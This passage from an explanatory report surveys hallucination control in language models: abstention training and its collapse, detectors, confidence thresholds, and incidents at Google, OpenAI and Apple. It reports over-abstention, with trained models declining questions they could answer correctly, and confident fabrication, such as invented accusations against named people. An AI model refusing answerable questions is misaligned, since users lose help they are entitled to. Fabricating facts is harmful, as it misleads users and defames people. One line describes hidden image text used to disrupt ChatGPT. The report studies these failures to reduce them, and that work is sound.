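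Gao and colleagues call this failure the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies to hard questions contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earns the highest reward in them. The model then abstains more often and gives fewer of the right answers that could reverse the trend. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

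Their remedy, KARL, rewards abstention only when every answer in the group is wrong. If even one is right, an abstention is penalised as much as an error. In the first stage of training, half of the questions also use plain rewards of 1 and 0, to keep the model answering. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
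|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way rewards | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Training with KARL produces more right answers than training with three-way rewards, but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a score that penalises abstention heavily. Qwen2.5-7B has a higher net score with three-way rewards (6.8) than with KARL (2.1), even though with three-way rewards it declines 83% of the questions. KARL would also discourage abstaining in the example with eight replies, where the model was wrong twice as often as it was right. It therefore suits products where a wrong answer does little harm.

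Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why a model can get stuck. Developers usually include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which ought to stop it from abstaining on everything. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, and v₀ their starting value. If p is the chance that the answer is right, L the penalty for an error, and β the strength of the pull back to the original model, then in the simplest case training changes v at the rate:

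a(1 − a) × [p − L(1 − p) − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket is the average score from answering, and the second is the safeguard that pulls the model back. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Both therefore have little effect when the model rarely answers.

This formula alone would not make a model decline easy questions, because answering them earns a positive score. But the same parameters influence the decision on every question, so if answering loses points on most training questions, the model can learn to decline the easy ones too.

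Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 questions that it found easy fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. When the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, and it took more than 6,000 steps to start recovering.

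Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, a common step that Wei, Yang and colleagues used, can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight replies are abstentions and one is wrong. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answer's reward is 0.875 below the mean and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its normalised reward is −2.65. With a penalty of 9, both numbers are nine times as large, so the result is the same. Once a model rarely answers, a developer that set a threshold of 90% would in effect be training with one of 50%.

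TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so this distortion did not change its threshold. Che and colleagues also suggest that TruthRL's training questions were probably less weighted towards ones the model got wrong.

One proposed solution is to make the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, c. The product then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The reward for the confidence report is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong, so the model maximises its expected reward by reporting the true probability that its answer is right.

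On its own, this score would reward a model for giving answers that are sure to be wrong. A model with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.76 on average if it reports 40% confidence, but one that gives a wrong answer and reports 0% scores 1. Che and colleagues therefore add 2 points for a right answer, which raises the first model's average to 1.56. With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to around 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they haven't shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

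### Training the model or checking its answers

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with a separate component that decides which answers to show. The experiments used Qwen3-14B and correctness thresholds of 65% and 85%.

The simplest check is to ask the original model whether its answer is true and convert its response into a probability. The researchers also trained a "selector" on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were right. The table averages the results over both thresholds and, for reinforcement learning, shows the best of four versions.

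| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: answers wrong | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Simple check | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

The selector did best on TriviaQA, the source of its training questions. With an 85% threshold, answering scores better than abstaining only if fewer than 15% of the answers are wrong. On TriviaQA, 11% were wrong. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, 34% were wrong, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

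These results don't show that selectors are better than reinforcement learning in general. The selector was trained on 2,000 questions, while reinforcement learning used 504, and the differences between the four versions varied from one training run to the next. In earlier experiments by the same team, all three models tested did better when errors were penalised than with rewards of 1 and 0. Automatic grading also overstated the error rates, because it marked correct answers wrong if they didn't match the reference wording. A check of 150 selected replies found 40 correct ones that it had marked wrong.

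One likely weakness of the reinforcement learning was that the model had too few abstentions to learn from. Under this scoring rule, if the model answers in all eight replies to a question, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so comparing the replies gives no information about when to abstain.

### How a model chooses between answering and abstaining

A model may answer a question even when it has information that the question is unanswerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that have no known answer or that come with documents lacking the necessary information.

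A model scores every possible opening before it writes its first word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for an opening that starts an answer and subtracted the highest score for one that starts an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference predicts an answer. The predictions matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the difference was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

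To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of a model. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, once while pushing all the gates open and once while pushing them all closed. The responsible components were those whose gates resisted. In the median model, they made up 5.2% of all components.

The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. Making the abstention components up to three times as strong reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but increased refusals of answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Even making them a thousand times as strong didn't eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

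A small additional network did better by reading these components' activity and deciding whether to answer. It refused 12.7% of the answerable questions, compared with 32% for the models' own first-word scores, and 81% of its decisions were right, a gain of 12 points. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions it hadn't seen in training. The experiment doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a birthday the model gets wrong, so the same components may not explain those.

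### The cost of declining too often

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 25 models abstain. It asked each model for short overviews of people, places and other subjects picked at random from the database Wikidata, with three particular facts included in each overview. A reply first had to match the general description of the subject. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both passed this step on 38.8% of questions, so they appear to know about the same amount. But Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 31.2% and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma-2-9B abstained on 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%.

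Llama-3.1-8B might also have got some of the declined questions right if it had attempted them, so it may be able to answer more questions correctly than Gemma-2-9B. Its abstentions were at least somewhat selective, because 44% of its attempted answers failed the first step, compared with 60% for Gemma-2-9B.

GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%. Among the questions they attempted, GPT-5-mini hallucinated on 8%, but GPT-oss-20B did so on 50%. The full GPT-5 hallucinated at about the same rate as GPT-5-mini while declining only 10% of questions. Robertson and colleagues didn't force the models to answer, so their results don't show how many of the declined questions the models could have answered correctly.

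The results suggest that OpenAI changed how it trains its smaller models. GPT-4.1-mini, released four months before GPT-5-mini, abstained on 0.4% of questions and hallucinated on 22% of those it attempted.

Abstention training also transfers poorly to new subjects. Gao and colleagues trained models with three-way rewards on general questions, then tested them on biomedical ones. Accuracy fell from 56% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 25% for Qwen2.5-7B. KARL avoided almost all of this loss. Kim and colleagues trained one version of Llama-2 7B to abstain and compared it with another version. The version trained to abstain was 9 points less accurate on Natural Questions, which was part of the training data, and 18 points less accurate on biomedical questions. A developer that tests only the subjects it trained on could miss much of the over-abstention.

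Irrelevant documents can also make a model decline to answer. Kim and colleagues told Llama 3 70B that it could decline if a document was unhelpful and it didn't know the answer. When they gave it unhelpful documents, it declined 43.3% of the questions it could reliably answer from memory. A bad web search could have the same effect on a chatbot.

Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid refusals. Users who get "I don't know" from one chatbot may switch to another that gives an answer, and they may not find out that the answer is wrong. Training on human ratings can also discourage refusals. *TIAR* (2026) argues that such training favours confident-sounding replies at the expense of accuracy, but in tests by Wei, Yang and colleagues, it slightly increased the average rate of wrong answers when models worked from memory and slightly reduced it when they had documents.

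A refusal is less frustrating if it helps the user find the answer. Robertson and colleagues recommend "constructive abstention", in which the model tells users where to find reliable information. A chatbot asked about PGGB, for example, could say that it doesn't recognise the abbreviation, ask where the user saw it, and suggest looking for the definition in the same document. KGHaluBench gives every abstention one point out of three, whether or not it helps the user. A test that rewarded useful refusals would also need to check the suggested sources, because a model can invent those too.

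## Detecting and withholding doubtful answers in use

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a runtime detector, which scores how doubtful each answer is while people use the product. The system then withholds answers that seem too doubtful. Some detectors compare repeated answers to the same question, some examine the model's internal activity, and others compare the answer with the documents it should be based on.

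### Repeated answers that disagree

Invented answers tend to change from one attempt to the next, which is why asking each question twice removed so many wrong answers in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a finer measure of this variation. It takes three steps:

1. Have the model answer the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
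2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. Another language model makes these judgements.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of the answers in each group:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model gives ten explanations of PGGB, which fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning. The entropy is then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. H would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if all ten differed in meaning, and 0 if they all agreed.

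But answers can agree and still be wrong. A model with outdated training data might give 2021 as the year of the latest Summer Olympics ten times out of ten. H would be 0, and the system would release the answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for errors that vary arbitrarily. For example, when they asked a model which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the right one, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

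Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. The simpler version, which counts answers, performs about as well and works even when only the model's text is available.

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy computed from the wording alone did worse, averaging 0.69, because it counts every rephrasing as a sign of doubt. The main tests used models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and Falcon.

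Newer tests differ on how well semantic entropy works. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy scored only 0.59 to 0.66. The study sampled five answers per question instead of ten, and included multiple-choice questions and TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. These choices probably explain part of the difference.

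Semantic entropy also depends on how answers are grouped. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, grouped answers only when their wording was identical, and semantic entropy did little better than chance on most datasets. Kotte attributes this to the crude grouping rather than to the method. A simpler score, based on how often the answers agreed, reached about 0.81 on two sets of factual questions.

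Overly strict grouping can also make a right answer look doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues asked the model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both are right, but the year doesn't imply the exact date, so the method put the answers in different groups and flagged them.

Long answers take more work to check. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A biography with forty claims would need at least 120 extra answers.

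### Probes of the model's internal activity

As a language model writes, it computes thousands of numbers for each word or piece of a word. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the text is wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the numbers anyway. Most of the effort goes into training the probe beforehand, which requires answers already marked right or wrong.

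Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes to detect hallucinations in long answers. They had five models answer questions, mostly at length, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or unsupported. The probe scores every piece of text, and each detail gets the highest score of any piece within it, because only part of a detail may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002".

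On LongFact questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Adding small trainable parts to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. These additions can change what the model writes, but the researchers trained them in a way that kept the changes very small. The enhanced probe did equally well on medical questions from a dataset it had not been trained on.

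The labels behind these scores contain mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes are also designed mainly to detect invented details, so they may miss a sentence that links a real judge to a real case she never heard.

A company that rents access to a closed model usually can't see the model's internal activity. It can instead run the finished text through an open model and probe that model's activity, though this requires running a second model. Obeso and colleagues found that probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when they were used on another model's text.

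The table shows results from Li and colleagues for seven detectors. Each range covers four models. SAPLMA and MIND are probes. The last column covers answers that the models wrote from retrieved documents.

| Detector | Extra answers needed | Question answering | Grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | five | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Contradictions between repeated answers | five | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 |
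| Confidence the model states in words | none | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Average probability of the words | none | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | none | 0.68–0.77 | 0.54–0.73 |
| SAPLMA | none | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 |
| MIND | none | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 |

For all four models, the average probability of the words in an answer predicted errors on question answering better than semantic entropy did. A system can record this probability with no extra computation, while semantic entropy requires generating repeated answers.

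The comparison somewhat favours probes, because Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test questions. A probe such as SAPLMA was therefore trained on questions similar to the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. Even the probes did poorly on summaries of news articles, where no detector scored above 0.70 on any of the four models.

### Checking an answer against its documents

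When a chatbot answers from retrieved documents, the developer can run a groundedness checker, which takes the documents, the answer and often the question, and estimates whether the documents support the answer. The checker is usually a language model, either a small one trained for this comparison or a general one given instructions. FACTS Grounding makes the same comparison in testing, but a runtime checker has to finish before the user sees the answer. The checker doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, but it has to read all the documents, so long ones make it slower and more expensive.

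Microsoft and Amazon began offering groundedness checkers to business customers in 2024. Amazon's checker, part of Bedrock Guardrails, gives each answer one score for how well the source documents support it and another for its relevance to the question. It blocks answers that score below thresholds the customer chooses. Microsoft's checker, part of Azure AI Content Safety, marks unsupported passages and can also rewrite them to match the documents.

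Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors, none of which separately checks answers against the documents. On grounded answers, the best detector for each model scored between 0.70 and 0.84. A groundedness checker that scores no higher is probably not worth the extra computing.

As with FACTS Grounding, an answer that repeats a mistake in the documents will pass, so a company that uses a checker also has to keep its documents correct and current.

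### From a score to a decision

A developer turns doubt scores into decisions by choosing a threshold. The system releases answers that score below it. For the rest, it can block the answer and say that it doesn't know, have the model try again, search for evidence and write a new answer, or pass the question to a person. Trying again can help when errors vary between attempts, but correcting an outdated date that the model gives every time requires a search.

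Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Its detector catches 70% of the wrong answers and raises false alarms on 10% of the right ones:

| | Released | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The share of released answers that are wrong falls from 10% to 3.6% (30/840). Coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, falls to 84%. More than half of the 160 withheld answers are right. If a person needs three minutes to deal with each withheld answer, all 160 will take eight hours.

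The net score actually falls, from 80 to 78, because the system loses 90 right answers to remove 70 wrong ones. The detector is therefore worth using only if a wrong answer does more harm than about 1.3 right answers do good. Let e be the error rate without the detector, s the share of wrong answers it catches, f its false-alarm rate and L the penalty for a wrong answer, with a right answer worth 1 point and a withheld one worth nothing. Withholding pays off when:

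L > f(1 − e) / (s × e)

If the chatbot improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the same detector will withhold 99 right answers to catch 7 wrong ones, and L has to be above 14. A threshold that suited last year's model may therefore be too strict for this year's, so the developer should reset it whenever the error rate changes.

The detector in this example is about as good as the best probes of Obeso and colleagues on long answers, which caught roughly 70% of unsupported details while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones. If false alarms are independent, an answer with 20 supported details has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. A system that blocked the whole answer after any alarm would therefore block most long answers, so it makes more sense to remove or recheck individual passages.

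The tradeoff between preventing hallucinations and keeping correct answers was also poor on short, difficult questions. Without a detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Obeso and colleagues then had the system stop and say "I don't know" whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for real products.

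Withholding answers with a detector and a threshold outside the model may still be a better choice than training the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal coverage on three models and three sets of factual questions. One of the trained versions used the three-way rewards of Wei, Yang and colleagues. Of the questions that these models declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. When semantic entropy was used to withhold the same number of the original model's answers, 84.6% of them were wrong, so the training had not made the models better at choosing what to decline.

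The trained models still made fewer errors, because the training had also improved their answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and then added a probe. At equal coverage, the error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than with three-way rewards. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, whose error rate was 5 points lower. For the other two models, the error rate averaged 0.3 points higher.

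The gate's clearest advantage is that a developer can change its threshold at any time, for example to make it stricter for medical questions than for trivia. Changing a trained model's coverage requires retraining, which may not work. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. The gate does need some maintenance, because training a model for accuracy can make its signals of uncertainty less informative. Refitting the probe afterwards mostly solved this.

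### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer could try several thresholds on test questions and pick one that gives an acceptable error rate. But that rate may have been low by chance, and the error rate in use may be higher. Conformal risk control is a family of statistical methods that add a safety margin to allow for this.

In the version Kotte describes, the developer chooses a target error rate, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance δ of missing it, here also 10%. The method then starts with the strictest threshold and computes an upper limit on the true error rate from the n test answers that the threshold would release:

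upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

If the limit is no higher than the target, the method moves to the next, looser threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The table shows an invented example with 2,000 test questions.

| Minimum confidence for release | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
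| 0.9 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 7.0% | pass |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% | 8.4% | pass |
| 0.7 | 1,400 | 105 | 7.5% | 10.8% | fail |

The developer would use 0.8. Without the margin, 0.7 would also have looked safe. The procedure guarantees at most a one-in-ten chance of choosing a threshold with a true error rate above 10%.

Strict targets require a lot of test data. In the earlier example, 3.6% of 840 released answers were wrong, which gives an upper limit of 7.8% on the true error rate. To lower that limit to 5% at the same observed error rate, the developer would need about 7,300 released test answers. Kotte also tested more complex formulas, which often need fewer answers.

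No amount of data helps if the model is wrong too often for the target. Let μ be the model's error rate without a gate and α the target. Even a perfect detector must then withhold at least this share of the answers:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For example, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% when it picked out names in news text. To reduce that rate to 10%, a gate would have to withhold at least 15.6% of the model's answers. On NQ-Open, five smaller models had an average error rate of 80%, so a gate would have to withhold at least 78% of answers to reach the same 10%.

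Kotte tested the method on 716 combinations of models, datasets, confidence scores and target error rates of up to 20%. The formula above found an acceptable threshold for only 51 of them, and the best alternative found one for 80. Over five different splits of the data, the best alternative found a threshold in 409 cases, and the guarantee failed in only one of them, where the error rate on new test questions exceeded the target.

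The guarantee holds only if the questions in use come from the same source as the test questions. A developer that sets its threshold on trivia has no guarantee for legal questions, and has none even for trivia if it picked the threshold without a safety margin. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes thresholds on separate test data but claims no formal guarantee for its method.

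The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all questions, a limitation that *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's released answers are about geography and 10% are about drug doses. If 2% of the geography answers and 32% of the dose answers are wrong, the overall error rate is 5%. The chatbot would meet a 5% target while giving dangerous advice in almost a third of its dose answers. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each subject, but each threshold needs its own test data.

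### Combining an instruction with a gate

The cheapest way to get a model to abstain is to tell it to do so when it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested whether adding a gate improves on this. The gate samples three answers, rephrases the question and asks again, then computes three scores between 0 and 1:

- A, the share of the three answers that agree with the majority
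- P, how similar the answers to the original and rephrased questions are
- C, the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text

It combines them into a measure of missing support:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

If S is above 0.55, the system abstains. In the combined version, it abstains if either the model or the gate decides to.

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. The first kind could be answered from the supplied text. For the other four kinds, the text lacked the answer, contained two conflicting answers, covered only the general topic, or came with pressure to answer confidently. The right response to those 40 questions was to abstain. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all 50 questions.

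| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate alone failed mostly on conflicting sources, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on seven of the ten questions. The models picked one of the two sources and consistently repeated its answer. These answers scored at least 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C, so S was at most 0.54, just low enough for the gate to release them. The instruction prevented all of these errors in the two GPT-4o models, but it also made each decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate alone declined none.

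Hintsanen concludes that the two methods work best together, but there is little evidence for this. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and removed one of three hallucinations with GPT-3.5-turbo. Even the perfect results, with no hallucinations on 40 questions that call for abstention, are compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to 7.5% by the rule of three.

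A second test used 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supplied text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 when told to, while the gate blocked all 100. But every answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one, so any gate that blocked everything would have got a perfect score. Without supplied text, C is always 0, which makes this gate much stricter. The results suggest that a gate can help when a model follows instructions poorly. All three models are old, though, and newer ones may need that help less.

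### Errors that look confident

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently, and these may become a larger share of all errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between attempts, but that consistent errors stay about as common or increase. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on consistent errors. Popular misconceptions are one likely source of these errors. A model can repeat a misconception in every sample and state it with confidence, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

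A second model can help detect errors that a model makes consistently, because different models often make different ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, a probe that also used another model's internal activity was significantly better at detecting these errors. A second model would probably help less with misconceptions that are common in all models' training text.

Questions that have no answer cause similar trouble. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues on such questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Their small network, which takes its input from the model components involved in the decision to answer, reached 0.86.

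In long answers, one invented detail can make the next look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, computed semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, for unsupported claims by four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. There were almost four times as many follow-up claims as first ones. This favours detectors that work while the model is writing, because stopping at the first invented detail could prevent the ones built on it.

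### Questions that differ from the test

Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, to test what happens when the main assumption of conformal risk control fails. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. This was a severe test, because the models got between 40% and 84% of the new questions wrong, and any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the target.

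Gradual change is easier to handle. In a simulation of gradual change, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in reduced this to one, but this requires someone to keep checking whether the released answers were right.

Trained detectors also do worse on questions or answers unlike those they were trained on. On NQ-Open, the selector that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question. Obeso and colleagues found that, on long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers did almost as well on short ones, so a developer that can label only one set should probably label long answers.

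Users' questions change after launch, for instance when a new law comes into force, so a developer needs to keep grading a sample of recent conversations. The sample should include withheld answers, because users who receive "I don't know" can't report that the withheld answer was right.

### Delay and cost

Semantic entropy with ten samples makes the model write about eleven times as many answers, and the system also has to compare their meanings. Producing the samples at the same time limits the delay but not the computation. Chatbots usually show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but a system that checks finished answers has to hold the text back, so users wait longer even for answers that pass.

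Probes avoid most of this delay because they score the text as it appears. Other single-pass methods may also be good enough. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combined the average and highest uncertainty over the words of one answer into a score. Across ten models and eight sets of questions, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers. Calculating the score requires each word's probability, which some companies don't reveal to customers.

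A developer can also check every answer with a detector that needs little computation, then check only the flagged answers with one that needs more. In the example with 1,000 answers, checking the 160 flagged ones with semantic entropy would require generating 1,600 extra answers instead of 10,000. The second check could keep some of the 90 right answers from being withheld, but it would not catch the 30 wrong ones that the first detector missed.

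## Blocking topics and withdrawing features

Runtime detectors score answers one at a time. A developer can also restrict a whole class of requests by blocking a phrase, turning off an AI feature for a particular subject, or withdrawing the feature entirely. This can take only hours because nobody has to score individual answers, but it removes correct answers along with wrong ones.

### Google's AI Overviews

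In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. Users soon shared screenshots of absurd summaries. One used a satirical article to answer "How many rocks should I eat?", and another suggested using glue to stick cheese to pizza. Google's blog post *AI Overviews* explains what went wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024) dates the post to 30 May, about a week after the screenshots began to spread.

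Before launching AI Overviews, Google had people try to provoke failures, evaluated samples of typical queries, and ran the feature on a share of real search traffic. But practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries would have missed the question. Hardly any web pages discussed it seriously, and one of the few that discussed it at all was a satirical article republished by a geological software company. The overview repeated the article faithfully, so a groundedness checker would have passed it.

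Google made more than a dozen changes, several of them restrictions:

- It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, which should not get an overview.
- It limited the use of satire and humour as sources.
- It limited the use of forum posts and other user-written content in answers that could give misleading advice.
- It stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had been less helpful, and added further limits on health.

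Google already aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news. It says it prefers changes that cover broad sets of queries to fixes for individual queries, because the broad changes also work on questions nobody has asked yet.

The post gives no error rate from before or after the changes. Google says it found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. But a violation means harmful or obscene content, so most factual errors probably wouldn't count.

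Google also said it had built the overviews to "only show information that is backed up by top web results". But States United's *AI and Elections* reports that later research, done for the New York Times in early 2026, found that overviews often cited sources that didn't support their statements. The error rate was 37% to 56%, depending on the model. These figures count unsupported statements, which can still be true.

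In January 2026 Google used a much narrower block. The Guardian had found that overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Readers could wrongly conclude that their results were healthy, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. On Sunday 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that both still had no overview on Tuesday morning.

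IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the queries could still produce an overview. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) likewise found that Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole. The investigation had covered more than liver tests, and *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026) mentions a critical error about pancreatic cancer.

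This looks like the query-by-query fixing that Google had said it avoids. The company may have been working on a broader change at the same time, but it told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals. Users lost little from the block, since they still got the ordinary search results.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it lifted that block within days.

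OpenAI didn't explain the other names at the time, but two of the men had publicly complained about invented accusations. In 2023, Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. That same year, Turley, an American law professor, wrote that ChatGPT had made up a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. OpenAI probably added the filter to prevent more such answers.

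This kind of filter blocks everything about the person, not only the false accusation. ChatGPT could not have told a user that Hood exposed the bribery. The filter also affects other people with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to write out the class list. The filter is also easy to abuse. Riley Goodside, an engineer who studies such weaknesses, showed that a blocked name in faint type inside an image could interrupt a conversation.

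A filter that looks only for a person's name can miss an accusation that doesn't contain it. If ChatGPT made the same false claim about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire", Hood's office at the time, readers could still tell it was about him.

### Apple's news alerts

Apple's notification summaries condense several alerts from one app into a sentence. In December 2024, some iPhone users received a summary under the BBC's logo with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself.

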